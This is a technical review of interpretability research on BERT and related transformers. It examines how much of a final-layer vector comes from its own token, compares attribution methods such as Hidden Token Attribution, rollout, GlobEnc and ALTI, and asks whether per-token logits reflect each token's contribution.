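They also searched for collisions in trained models, including GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi-4-mini. They set the threshold for a collision at a distance of one millionth and found none among 100,000 texts, or about 5 billion pairs. The two closest final-layer vectors in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart.

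The theorem is consistent with the common view that transformers lose information. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes injectivity on arbitrary vectors, which normalization and attention lack, from injectivity on actual texts. Actual texts correspond to a finite set of vectors, and a function can map many vectors to the same output while still giving each vector in that set a different one.

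None of this work covers BERT. An encoder's components are smooth in the same sense, so a similar proof seems likely, but Nikolaou and colleagues don't give one. But their recovery algorithm, SIPIT, depends on the structure of a decoder, where the vector at the first position depends only on the first token. The algorithm tries vocabulary entries until one reproduces that vector, then moves on to the second position. Given the vectors from all positions of a layer in GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens each without an error.

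For a text of 15 tokens and a vocabulary the size of BERT's, this procedure needs at most about 458,000 trials. In an encoder, even the first vector depends on all the tokens, so they can't be tested one at a time. *InvBERT* (2021) estimates that there are 18 · 10⁶⁶ possible 15-token sentences, too many for exhaustive search. It instead uses trained models to reconstruct the text approximately.

### Recoverable does not mean dominant

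The theorem is poor support for the claim that token logits show each token's contribution. It says that a single vector at the last position identifies every token of the text, so recovering a token from a vector doesn't show that the token makes up most of it. In a text of twenty tokens, the vector identifies all twenty, but at most one can make up most of it. Something similar is true of encoders, at least in part. *Rep2Text* (2025) cites work by Song and Raghunathan that recovers an unordered collection of words from one BERT sentence embedding.

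A simple model makes the earlier example of a judgement shared by all positions precise. Suppose every final-layer vector in a text has the form

zᵢ = s + ε tᵢ

where s is a component of length 1 that all positions share, tᵢ is a component of length 1 that depends only on the token at position i, and ε is a small number. Suppose also that each tᵢ is a rotated copy of the token's input vector and that s is at right angles to all of them. A linear map can then delete s and undo the rotation. The result points in exactly the direction of the input vector, so a cosine lookup succeeds every time, whether ε is 1 or 0.01.

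Token logits behave quite differently. If a head multiplies each vector by a row of weights w, the logit at position i is

w · zᵢ = w · s + ε (w · tᵢ)

With ε = 0.01, w · s = 3 and values of w · tᵢ between −2 and 2, all the logits lie between 2.98 and 3.02. The lookup identifies every token, but the head gives them all nearly the same score, which comes from the shared component.

Real vectors are noisier than this. A map trained on about 15,000 tokens couldn't find a token-specific part that was too small to distinguish from other variation, so the 93% identifiability rate implies some minimum size for that part. But the rate isn't enough to determine that minimum.

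The map can also use more of the vector than the output head can. It has access to all 768 dimensions and learns which ones reveal the token. The simplest output head for a two-class task has two rows of weights, so it responds to only two directions. If the vectors for "movie" and "mediocre" differ only in the other 766 dimensions, the lookup can distinguish them perfectly while the head gives them the same logits. But the head's two directions might instead contain a lot of information about token identity. The lookup experiment can't show which is true because it doesn't involve the head.

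Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case of this gap in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They trained very flexible maps to match a network's internal vectors to the steps of an algorithm, then tested each match by changing the vectors and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The maps fitted perfectly even for language models with random weights, which couldn't perform the task. The linear map of Brunner and colleagues is far more restricted, so its success is more informative. But it still shows only that the map can recover the information, not that the classifier uses it.

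Brunner and colleagues also used gradients to measure how strongly each input token influences each vector. In the last layer, another token had more influence than the original one at 30% of positions, but the lookup failed at only 7%. So at least 23% of the time, the lookup recovered the original token even though another token influenced the vector more.

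## How much of a final vector comes from its own token

Brunner and colleagues used a gradient-based measure and found that a token in BERT-base accounts for a median of only 10.7% of the influence on its own vector after the last layer. The figure depends heavily on how one measures influence, and 10.7% is probably too low. But the stronger sense of token identity requires a token to make up most of its final vector, and the other methods don't show that either.

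### Hidden Token Attribution

Brunner and colleagues call their measure Hidden Token Attribution. It starts from small changes: if the input vector at position j moved slightly, how far would the vector at position i move? The gradient ∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ gives the answer as a table of 768 by 768 numbers, one for the effect of each entry of xⱼ on each entry of zᵢ. They reduce the table to a single number, its norm, and divide by the total over all input positions:

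cᵢⱼ = ‖∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂zᵢ/∂xₖ‖

For each vector zᵢ, these values add up to 1, and cᵢᵢ is the own-token share. Suppose the norms for the vector at "movie" in the review of the mediocre film were 3 for "movie", 4 for "mediocre" and 13 for the other nine tokens together. The own-token share would be 3/20, or 15%, and "mediocre" would have more influence than "movie". Because a norm has no sign, the share doesn't show whether a token pushes the vector towards "negative" or "positive".

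They applied the measure to the pre-trained BERT-base and the sentence pairs from the lookup experiment. The median own-token share is 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the first three layers, the token at a position always contributes more to that position's vector than any other single token does. Another token contributes more at 18% of positions by layer 6, and at 30% in the last two layers.

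The texts average 58 tokens, so an equal division would give each token 1.7%. A token with a 10.7% share has nearly seven times the influence of an average other token, though the other tokens combined have far more influence than it does.

Repeated words might explain some of the positions where another token contributes more than the position's own token. Many of the sentence pairs are paraphrases, and Brunner and colleagues show that the vector at "long" in one sentence draws on its counterpart in the other. However, they found slightly more of these positions in CoLA, which uses single sentences, so repeated words are unlikely to be the main cause.

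The own-token share was also slightly larger on CoLA, but sentences there average only 11 tokens, so an equal split would give each token 9%. If the own-token share were 15% in such a sentence, the other ten tokens would average 8.5% each, and the token would have less than twice the influence of the average other token. The review of the mediocre film is about this long.

From layer 4 onwards, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs keep a larger share of their own vectors than determiners, prepositions and pronouns do. This agrees with the finding that frequent words take in more context in each attention block. So the vector at "mediocre" probably depends more on its own token than the vector at "the" does.

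Most of the context comes from nearby words, although distant ones contribute more in later layers. For example, the vector at "strategy" includes information from "growth" in the phrase "growth strategy". The exception is [CLS], which in the pre-trained model gets the most context from the tokens around the [SEP] between the two sentences, probably because BERT's next-sentence prediction task uses [CLS].

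### A small share and a high recovery rate

A lookup can recover 93% of the tokens from these vectors because it compares candidates one at a time, whereas the own-token share compares one token with all the others combined. A token with a share of 10.7% can usually be distinguished from other tokens whose shares average 1.6%.

The lookup often succeeds even where another token has more influence, probably because a token's own information reaches the last layer in a different form from information from its context. Residual connections carry the token's vector forward at the same position, and only the normalizations rescale it. Information from other positions first passes through the attention heads' matrices. A trained map can therefore separate the two, whereas the norm of a gradient weights all directions equally.

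### The objection that gradients leave out the input

Kobayashi and colleagues object that a gradient measures how much an output would change if an input vector changed, but not how much the actual vector contributes. Suppose an output equals 2*a* + *b*, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 10. The gradients are 2 and 1, so *a* has two thirds of the influence as measured by gradients. But the terms of the sum are 2 and 10, so *a* contributes only one sixth of the output.

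Differences in the length of input vectors are probably not the main problem in BERT. Layer normalization follows every block, and BERT also applies it before the first layer (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022, *How to Dissect a Muppet*), so vectors enter each block with similar lengths. Correcting for any remaining differences couldn't raise the own-token share everywhere. A longer input vector would increase its token's contribution to every vector in the text, so the own-token share would fall at the position with the shortest input vector.

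Direction matters more. The norm of a gradient reflects the effect of changes in all directions, but an actual vector points in only one, and attention may shrink that direction more than others. A rough calculation for a single attention block shows how much difference this can make. Kobayashi and colleagues estimated that attention in BERT-base shrinks random vectors to 0.88 of their length, and a position gives about 3% of its attention to itself. The residual connection passes on any change at its own position in full. If all attention heads used the same weights, and these stayed fixed, the position's own share of the sensitivity would be

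(1 + 0.03 × 0.88) / (1 + 0.88) ≈ 55%

When the actual vectors are measured before normalization, the preserving part is about 78% of the two parts combined. A gradient norm doesn't capture why the vectors that attention actually contributes are so short. The objection is therefore serious, and Hidden Token Attribution probably understates how much of a final vector comes from its own token.

Modarressi and colleagues modified the measure by multiplying each gradient by the entries of the input vector before taking the norm. This accounts for the size of each entry, but not for entries whose effects cancel. They used it only to check their maps of single layers, on 256 film reviews, so their results don't include a corrected value for the 10.7%. The sample was small partly because the calculation took about two hours, compared with five seconds for all their other maps of the same reviews.

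Gradients also have the advantage of passing through every part of the network. They include changes in the attention weights, which the exact decomposition of an attention block treats as fixed, and the effects of the feed-forward networks, which most other measures of mixing leave out.

### From one block to twelve

The simplest way to estimate how much of a token remains after the whole encoder is to multiply the shares preserved in each block. The average mixing ratio in BERT-base is 18.8%, which leaves 81.2% for the preserving part. If each block kept 81.2% of what a vector contained and took the rest from other positions, the original token's share would shrink to 0.812¹², or about 8%, after twelve blocks. Small amounts of mixing could thus add up to a final vector that comes almost entirely from context. BERT-large mixes less in each block but has 24 blocks, so by the same calculation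 it would keep only about 2%.

This calculation is only an illustration, since the 81.2% compares lengths, and lengths don't compound like shares of a fixed whole. If each block instead added its context at right angles to everything already in the vector, parts with lengths of 81.2 and 18.8 would produce a vector about 83.3 long, and the preserved part would be 97.4% as long as the whole. After twelve blocks, the component from the original token would still be about 73% as long as the final vector. We can't tell from the mixing ratio alone which calculation is more accurate. Both leave out the feed-forward networks and any information about "movie" that reaches other positions and later returns.

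| | After layer 1 | After layer 6 | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by 0.812 per block | 81.2% | 28.7% | 8.2% |
| Adding context at right angles | 97.4% | 85.5% | 73.1% |
| Median own-token share, Hidden Token Attribution | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |

The 8.2% in the first row is close to the measured 10.7%, but this is not confirmation, because the same two rows are far apart after the first layer. Heavier mixing in the early blocks can't explain that gap. Even at the position with the most mixing in BERT-base, Kobayashi and colleagues found a mixing ratio of 61.3% on Wikipedia text, which leaves 38.7% for the preserving part, more than the median of 30.6% in the gradient measure.

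Much of the gap may come from how the two measures add up context. The mixing ratio uses the length of the combined context terms, while Hidden Token Attribution adds the lengths of the separate terms. Suppose the preserving part has length 81, and 57 other tokens contribute equal pieces, at right angles to one another, whose sum has length 19. Each piece is then about 2.5 long, and their separate lengths add up to about 143. For the same vector, the position's own share is 81% by the first method and 81/(81 + 143), or 36%, by the second.

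At the last layer, the same arithmetic would raise a token's own share from 10.7% to a little under half in a text of 58 tokens. The share would stay closer to 10.7% if contributions point the same way, as when "mediocre" and "bad" both add a negative judgement. Brunner and colleagues' result therefore doesn't mean that 89.3% of a final vector comes from context, but the token's own share is below half even in the generous calculation.

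### Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI

Several methods use a whole table of shares for each layer instead of one average. The oldest is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020. Row i of a layer's table shows how much each position contributes to position i. Half of every row comes from the attention weights, averaged over the heads, and the other half represents the residual connection:

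Âₗ = 0.5 Aₗ + 0.5 I

R = Â₁₂ · Â₁₁ · … · Â₁

Here A is the table of attention weights, and I is the identity matrix, which assigns each position entirely to itself. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) explains that multiplying the tables adds up all the paths from an input token to a final position. If two positions each keep 80% and take 20% from the other in each layer, a token's own share after two layers is 0.8 × 0.8 (the path that stays) + 0.2 × 0.2 (the path that leaves and returns) = 68%.

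The result depends largely on the assumption that the residual connection contributes half of each layer's output. The path that uses only residual connections has a weight of 0.5¹², or 1 in 4,096, so almost all of a token's share in its own final vector must come from attention to itself or from paths that pass through other positions and return. If each layer instead drew the measured 18.8% from the other positions, in equal parts, the same multiplication would give an own-token share of about 9% in a text of 58 tokens and 15% in a text of 11.

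GlobEnc, the method of Modarressi and colleagues, still multiplies the layers' tables together but replaces the attention weights with the norms of the terms in the exact decomposition. It includes the residual connections and both normalizations of each layer. On film reviews, the ranking of tokens for [CLS] from the last layer's table alone had a correlation of 0.41 with a gradient-based ranking. Multiplying the tables of all twelve layers raised the correlation to 0.77. This makes sense if positions in late layers no longer represent single tokens. Attention from [CLS] to the position of "movie" would then also collect information from "mediocre" that earlier layers mixed into that position.

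In Modarressi and colleagues' BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews, the final [CLS] vector for "a deep and meaningful film." draws mainly on "meaningful". They report that the final vectors of other tokens likewise draw mainly on sentiment words. This evidence is directly relevant to token logits because it comes from a fine-tuned classifier.

Part of this similarity between positions may come from the method, since multiplying many tables of positive shares tends to make the rows of the product alike. But the multiplication alone doesn't determine which words all the rows favour, so the focus on sentiment words seems to be a property of the model. The evidence for this focus is a few example maps, and it doesn't include an average own-token share for word positions.

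Ferrando and colleagues argue that lengths are a poor measure of contribution for two reasons. The vectors that a transformer produces tend to point in similar directions, so it matters where each term points as well as how long it is. A few entries also take on extreme values, which dominate a length because it squares every entry. Their method, ALTI, measures how close each term lies to the output of the attention block:

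cᵢⱼ ∝ max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − Tᵢⱼ‖₁)

Here yᵢ is the block's output at position i, Tᵢⱼ is the term from position j, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. ALTI scales the results to sum to 1 for each position, then multiplies the layers' tables as rollout does.

Suppose a position's own term is (3, 2) and the context term is (1, −1), so the output is (4, 1), whose absolute values add up to 5. ALTI scores each term by subtracting its L1 distance to the output from this sum, with a minimum score of 0. The own term is at a distance of 2 and scores 3, while the context term is at a distance of 5 and scores 0. ALTI therefore attributes the whole output to the position itself, even though the context term changed the output. Comparing the terms' Euclidean lengths would attribute 28% to context.

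ALTI does better than GlobEnc and rollout in deletion tests. Ferrando and colleagues removed the top-ranked tokens from film reviews and measured how far BERT's probability for its predicted class fell. Averaged over several amounts of deletion, it fell by 0.317 with ALTI, 0.174 with GlobEnc and 0.074 with rollout. These results are about which tokens contribute to [CLS]. For word positions in the last layer, Ferrando and colleagues show a map of one review, "a clever blend of fact and fiction".

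Of the two newer methods, GlobEnc failed without the normalization after the feed-forward network, while adding it to ALTI had a negligible effect. This is probably because extreme entries affect ALTI's sums of absolute values less than they affect GlobEnc's lengths. All three methods leave out what the feed-forward networks add to a vector. They also treat contributions as positive amounts, so they cannot show one token cancelling what another has added.

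### Splitting the final vector by component

Mickus and colleagues divide a vector by the part of the network that produced each piece, instead of by token. They write the final-layer vector at a position as an exact sum of four terms:

z = i + h + f + c

The term i is the position's input vector after all the rescaling by the layer normalizations. The outputs of all attention blocks make up h, and those of all feed-forward networks make up f. The remaining term, c, collects the learned constants and the means that layer normalization subtracts. If G is the entry-by-entry product of the learned scalings and S the product of the standard deviations in all 24 normalizations, then

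i = (G / S) ⊙ x

where x is the input vector. To measure the importance of a term t, Mickus and colleagues use its projection onto the whole vector:

μ(t) = (z · t) / ‖z‖²

The four values add up to 1. A term's value is large if the term is long and points in the same direction as the final vector, and negative if it points in the opposite direction.

They calculated these values for BERT-base on 10,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings. The input term dominates at first but falls to 0.045 at the last layer. Attention never averages more than 0.3, while the feed-forward networks account for 0.4 or more at most layers. The constants make up as much as 23% of the final vector. The input term and the constants are smaller in two fine-tuned versions, one for finding names and one for answering questions.

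The 4.5% for the input term and the 10.7% from Hidden Token Attribution measure different things. The input term includes only what travels along the residual connections. If a feed-forward network responds to "mediocre" by adding negative sentiment to the vector at that position, that addition counts towards f, even though "mediocre" caused it. The attention term also includes the position's attention to itself. So the remaining 95.5% includes some of the token's own effects as well as context, plus constants that don't come from any token.

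Small as it is, the input term still seems to identify its token. Mickus and colleagues masked or replaced words as in BERT's initial training, then trained a linear classifier to predict the original words from single terms of the final vector. With the input term alone, it was right 15.1% of the time. At the 80% of positions with [MASK], this term contains no trace of the missing word, so the classifier could do little better than guess "the", which accounts for 6% of the targets. If it also recovered every word at the 10% of positions left unchanged, it would reach

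0.10 + 0.80 × 0.06 ≈ 14.8%

The measured result is close to what we would expect if a term that makes up less than a twentieth of the vector still identified most of the visible words.

The feed-forward term shows that a term's size is a poor guide to its effect on a head. From that term alone, a newly trained classifier correctly predicted 53.8% of the words, but BERT's own word-predicting head predicted only 1.4%. Given the full vector, BERT's head predicted 57.3%.

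### What the feed-forward networks change

The feed-forward networks are the largest component in this split, but rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI omit their output. These networks process each position separately, but they can strengthen or weaken the context that attention has brought to it.

In their 2023 study, Kobayashi and colleagues extended the exact decomposition to include this step. The difficulty is the nonlinear function g, because g of a sum is not the sum of the separate values of g. They use integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a straight line from zero to the actual input. If token j contributes uⱼ to a unit whose total input is U, its part of the output is

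uⱼ ∫₀¹ g′(αU) dα = uⱼ · g(U) / U

Within a unit, each token's contribution changes by the same factor, which is also the rule in DecompX. The factor differs between units, so the relative size of the tokens' contributions can change. Suppose "movie" contributes −4 to one unit and 1 to another, while "bad" contributes 1 and 2. Before the nonlinear function, "movie" has the larger contribution, with a length of 4.1 compared with 2.2 for "bad". The first unit's total input is −3, which the function reduces to almost zero. The second unit's total is 3, which passes through nearly unchanged. Afterwards, the contribution of "movie" has a length of about 1 and that of "bad" about 2.

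To see how often such shifts occur, Kobayashi and colleagues compared maps of token contributions before and after each step, measuring change as 1 minus the rank correlation. In BERT-base, the feed-forward networks changed the maps by 0.21 on average, and the normalization after them by 0.27. The feed-forward networks in layers 3 and 9 to 11 changed the maps most, so some of the largest changes occur shortly before the vectors reach the output head.

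GlobEnc and ALTI work reasonably well without accounting for the feed-forward networks, possibly because the residual connection and normalization around each network partly cancel its effect. Mickus and colleagues tried to replace each network with a linear map, whose output can be divided between tokens without choosing a convention, but 30% to 60% of the variation in the network's output remained unexplained.

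## What training does to the last layer

BERT is pre-trained to reproduce words from its last layer, which helps explain why tokens are so easy to recover from that layer's vectors. Fine-tuning for classification replaces that objective with a loss that depends only on the final [CLS] vector, and the vectors at the words change as a side effect. In a fine-tuned sentiment classifier, the vectors at other positions then give the right class almost as often as the [CLS] vector does. A token logit can therefore reflect the class of the whole sentence rather than anything the token contributed.

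### Why masked-word training favours identity

Masked-word training selects 15% of positions for prediction. A tenth of these contain a random token, and another tenth still contain the original word. When a word is visible, the model can distinguish an original word from a random one only by how well it fits the context.

A short calculation gives the best prediction. Suppose the rest of the text gives a word w the probability p, and random replacements come evenly from the 30,000 entries of BERT's vocabulary. Since unchanged and random tokens are equally common among the selected positions, the probability that a visible w is the original word is

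P(w is original) = p / (p + 1/30,000)

If the context gives "movie" a probability of 1%, a visible "movie" at a selected position has a 99.7% chance of being the original word. A word with a probability of 1 in 30,000 still has a 50% chance. The model therefore does best if it reproduces nearly every visible word that makes sense in context. To do this, the head must be able to recover the visible word from the final-layer vector, so the loss directly favours keeping token identity there, although only 1.5% of all tokens are both selected and unchanged.

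### Identity lost and rebuilt

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, measured how token identity develops under this objective. They trained models with the same six-layer architecture on three tasks: predicting masked words, predicting the next word, and translating. For each layer, they estimated the mutual information between a vector and the token at its position, which is the amount by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the token. This is hard to calculate for continuous vectors. They therefore sorted the vectors of 5 million occurrences of frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters and used the cluster c in place of the vector:

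I(T; C) = Σ p(t, c) log [ p(t, c) / (p(t) p(c)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of a token t and a cluster c. The mutual information fell with depth in the next-word model and fell less sharply in the translation model. In the masked-word model, it fell at first but recovered in the top two layers. A second test gave a similar curve. For each of 100 words, Voita and colleagues mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of words that have similar embeddings, such as "is" and "are", and counted how often a vector's nearest neighbours were occurrences of the same word.

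Voita and colleagues also found that where a random token had replaced the original, information about the random token decreased with depth while information about the original increased. The top layers of such a model thus build up its prediction for each position. In ordinary text the prediction is usually the visible word, so the final vector identifies its token. However, they infer that some of the recovered information comes from the context.

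This weakens the link between the first two steps of Abbasi and colleagues' argument. They attribute token identity in the last layer to attention blocks that preserve their input, but a vector could also identify "movie" because the surrounding words make "movie" likely.

It is less clear how far this happens in BERT itself. The estimate relies on clusters, which follow the largest differences between vectors, so it can fall and rise again as token identity becomes less and then more prominent, even if the information never leaves the position. Brunner and colleagues' results suggest that much of it stays, since their map for BERT's last layer worked even better on almost every earlier layer. Li and Subramani also found no recovery near the output with their classifiers for BERT-base, and the linear one identified fewer lexemes at the end than in the middle.

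### What the classification loss changes

The final-layer vector at "movie" doesn't enter the fine-tuning loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to that vector is therefore zero, so training doesn't optimize what the vector contains.

The vector changes anyway, because all positions share the same weights. If training changes the last layer's weights θ by a small amount Δθ, then, for a fixed input to the layer,

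Δzᵢ ≈ (∂zᵢ/∂θ) Δθ

at every position i, although training chooses Δθ only for its effect on the vector at [CLS]. Suppose an attention head in the last layer becomes better at collecting negative words for [CLS]. The same attention head also operates at "movie", and if it distributes its attention there in a similar way, it adds the same negative judgement to that vector.

Changing the word vectors in earlier layers can reduce the loss more directly, because [CLS] attends to those vectors in later layers. If a negative judgement has spread to the word vectors by layer 10, [CLS] can use it in layers 11 and 12, and removing it from the word vectors afterwards wouldn't reduce the loss.

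Fine-tuning changes the upper layers most. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant et al. (2020) calculated the cosine similarity of every pair in a sample of 5,000 tokens, before and after fine-tuning, and correlated the two sets of similarities. For a model fine-tuned on MNLI, where the head reads [CLS], the similarities changed mainly in the top layers. The changes were larger on text like the fine-tuning data, so tests on Wikipedia could underestimate how much fine-tuning changes a film-review classifier. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reports a similar pattern for attention weights, which changed most in the last two layers in all but one of the tasks studied.

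Much of the content from pre-training survives fine-tuning, however. According to *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021), even the higher layers keep a correlation above 0.5 with their pre-trained versions. Merchant and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic labels from the vectors. Fine-tuning on MNLI lowered the part-of-speech score from 97.5 to 97.4, and the largest loss on any of the eight tasks was 2.2 points. With random weights, the scores were 6 to 41 points lower than with pre-trained BERT. These labels are not the same as word identity, but the results make it unlikely that fine-tuning erases most of the vectors' information about individual words. Merchant and colleagues add that a fine-tuned model may not use this information for its predictions.

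Fine-tuning also changes how some of the information is encoded. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) reports that fine-tuning strongly affects the top layers, and that the effect is especially strong when classifiers trained on the pre-trained vectors are applied to the fine-tuned ones without retraining.

### Looking up tokens after fine-tuning

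Brunner and colleagues compared pre-trained BERT with versions fine-tuned on MRPC and on CoLA, a grammatical acceptability task. They used the untrained lookup and tested one layer at a time. For layer 12, they matched each final-layer vector with the vectors that had entered that layer. After fine-tuning, the identifiability rate across the last layer dropped markedly when measured with L2 distance but only slightly with cosine distance. They conclude that fine-tuning only slightly affects token identity in the last layers.

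A cosine lookup can recover a token that an L2 lookup misses even when the vector consists mostly of something other than that token. Suppose the right candidate is (4, 1, 0) and a wrong one is (1, 1, 0). The last layer halves the right candidate's vector and adds a component that all positions share, which gives (2, 0.5, 3.6). The total length stays about the same, as layer normalization tends to ensure. The cosine lookup still picks the right candidate, with a similarity of 0.50 against 0.43. The L2 lookup picks the wrong one, which is 3.8 away, while the right one is 4.1 away. The shared component has length 3.6, and the token's own part has length 2.1.

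A change in vector lengths alone could also explain the result, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning adds a shared component. It also doesn't show how many input tokens a trained map could recover from the fine-tuned model, because the candidates came from layer 11 and already contained context.

Conti and colleagues provide further evidence from the BERT model whose final vectors in one negative review were often closest to "scenery". In 500 reviews, they replaced single tokens with the vocabulary entry that had the most similar embedding and measured how far the vectors moved in each layer. They chose the five tokens per review whose replacement changed the embeddings least, mostly punctuation marks and numbers. The average shift grew from layer to layer but fell in the last one.

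Conti and colleagues attribute the fall to fine-tuning, which in their view makes the last layer behave more like a classifier for the task. This is plausible, because replacing a comma rarely changes a review's verdict, so vectors that mostly encode the verdict would hardly move. But the last layer's vectors might be shorter, which would also reduce the distances. Conti and colleagues tested only the fine-tuned model, so the shift might also fall in pre-trained BERT.

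### Predicting the class from other positions

The most direct evidence comes from an attempt to make BERT faster. In *PoWER-BERT*, Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) examined whether a classifier needs all its vectors in every layer. Their fine-tuned model had an accuracy of 92.43% on film reviews (SST-2) when it used the final [CLS] vector. When they took the prediction from other positions, accuracy fell by only 1.2% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.23% across positions. They describe this as a change at inference, so they apparently used the trained head without retraining it, as LogAt does.

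The accuracy of about 91% means that the vectors at other positions contain the class of the whole sentence, in a form that a head trained on [CLS] can use. If the final vector at "the" contained little besides the word itself, no head could use it to determine whether a review was positive. At least for this task, the class the head predicts at a word usually comes from the review as a whole.

Many of these positions may have held padding tokens rather than words, because Goyal and colleagues pad all inputs to the same length and SST-2 consists mostly of short sentences. A padding token contributes nothing to the classification, so a head that returns the right class there must be using information from other tokens. The average may therefore be less informative about word positions than it seems, but the low standard deviation suggests that word and padding positions gave similar results.

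Accuracy depends only on which class has the higher logit, so it doesn't show whether "mediocre" gets a much higher logit for "negative" than "the" does. Given the two accuracies, the predictions from [CLS] and from the other positions must differ on at least 1.2% of the reviews, and they would differ on about 16% if their errors never coincided.

### How similar the final vectors are

Goyal and colleagues explain their result by a "diffusion of information". They calculated the cosine similarity of all pairs of vectors within each review and found that the average rises with depth. Researchers also call this effect token uniformity or over-smoothing. Shi, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph*, used the same measure:

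CosSim = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ(i≠j) cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)

where n is the number of tokens. In the last layer of RoBERTa, and of ALBERT, a variant of BERT that shares weights between layers, the average was above 0.9. Both models were fine-tuned on SQuAD, a task of marking answers in a passage. The head for this task reads the vectors at all positions and has to tell them apart, so a loss that reads only [CLS] can't be the sole cause of the similarity.

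For ALBERT fine-tuned on MRPC, where the head does classify whole inputs, the similarity was lowest in layer 10 and rose in layers 11 and 12. Of the classifiers attached to each layer, the one at layer 10 also had the lowest error rate.

Shi and colleagues also derived a condition under which a layer must bring its vectors closer together. Let d(H) be the distance between the vectors H of a text and the nearest state in which all positions have the same vector. Then

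d(Hₗ₊₁) ≤ v · d(Hₗ), where v = (1 + s²)(1 + √λ · h · s) / (σ₁σ₂)

Here, s is the largest singular value of the weight matrices, λ depends on the attention weights, h is the number of attention heads, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the smallest standard deviations by which the layer's two normalizations divide. If v is below 1, the distance shrinks. Shi and colleagues tested this condition in the last layer of fine-tuned BERT models by neglecting s and checking whether σ₁σ₂ exceeds 1. It did for all inputs from STS-B, a task of rating sentence similarity, and for some from CoLA and SQuAD.

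In this check, σ₁σ₂ > 1 is necessary for v < 1 but not sufficient, because the numerator of v is never below 1. A smaller distance also doesn't imply a higher cosine similarity, since a layer that halved every vector would halve d and leave all the angles unchanged. The theorem offers a possible mechanism, but the measured similarities are better evidence. Shi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to BERT's post-norm design, so it may be weaker in pre-norm encoders such as ModernBERT.

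Not every task shows the rise in the last layer. In *Addressing Token Uniformity in Transformers via Singular Value Transformation*, Yan, Gui and colleagues (2022) examined how evenly the vectors of a text spread over different directions. On MRPC, the vectors became more uniform with depth through layer 12. On CoLA, uniformity grew through the middle layers but was lower in layer 12, which they attribute to supervision from the labels. If the labels act only through [CLS], supervision could explain why [CLS] moves away from the words, but it less easily explains why the words would move away from one another. They also found that the vectors never collapse completely onto fewer directions, so the differences between tokens become small without vanishing, which fits the finding that a trained map can still recover most tokens.

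### From similar vectors to similar logits

High cosine similarity doesn't by itself make token logits useless. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) compared four pre-trained encoders without fine-tuning. Tokens within a sentence were closer together in RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Electra than in BERT. In Electra, the [CLS] vector was almost at right angles to the average of the token vectors, yet the two did about equally well on tests of grammar and meaning. In RoBERTa, these two vectors were close together but performed very differently. Nastase and Merlo conclude that cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two vectors contain the same information.

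A head can also learn to use small differences between token vectors. *MOOSComp* (2025) examined encoders fine-tuned to shorten prompts by marking each token as "preserve" or "discard". In the last layer, tokens of the two classes remained highly similar, even though the head was trained to separate them. However, that head was trained on every token's vector. A head trained only on [CLS] is not trained to distinguish "mediocre" from "movie", so any difference between their logits is a by-product of learning to classify [CLS].

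The earlier model of a shared component shows how much the logits can still vary. Suppose again that zᵢ = s + ε tᵢ, where s and all the tᵢ have length 1, and now also that they are at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity of any two of the zᵢ is then 1/(1 + ε²). With w · s = 3 and w · tᵢ between −2 and 2, as before, the logits fall into the following ranges.

| Cosine similarity | ε | Range of token logits |
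|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 to 5.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 2.33 to 3.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 2.80 to 3.20 |

In all three rows, every token has a positive logit, even those whose own part counts against the class. Abbasi and colleagues' reading of the sign therefore fails once the shared component is large enough to determine the sign. The ranking is more robust because, in this model, it depends only on the tokens' own parts, however small ε is. Subtracting the average logit would remove the shared component.

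In practice, the context that a vector takes in varies by position and comes mostly from nearby words. In the review, "is" is next to "mediocre" and "The" is three words away, so the vector at "is" may contain more of the negative judgement. It would then get a higher logit for "negative" than "The", although neither word expresses an opinion. Subtracting the average would not correct this.

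## What the output head computes at each token

If the output head is linear, a token logit is exactly the sum of a part from the token itself and a part from its context. The token's own part can make up most of its final-layer vector and still have little effect on the logit. In a classifier that uses [CLS], the prediction doesn't depend on the final-layer vectors at the words. A token logit can therefore be a clue to which words matter, but it isn't a term in the model's output.

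### The best case for token logits

Suppose the head is a single matrix with one row of weights per class. Let the final-layer vector at position i be zᵢ = oᵢ + mᵢ, where oᵢ comes from the position's own token and mᵢ from its context. For a class with weights w and bias b, the token logit is

w · zᵢ + b = w · oᵢ + w · mᵢ + b

If mᵢ is negligible, the logit is w · oᵢ plus a constant that is the same for every token. It then measures how much evidence for the class the token's own vector contains in the direction the classifier uses. Other information in the vector at "mediocre", such as the word's part of speech, does not affect the score.

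A score that includes the head can tell classes apart, which is an advantage over measures based on vector length, which count every direction equally. Modarressi and colleagues give an example from MNLI in which the model predicted that one sentence follows from the other. GlobEnc and ALTI, which leave out the head, rated "or bolted" as important, although these words mattered for a different class, "contradiction".

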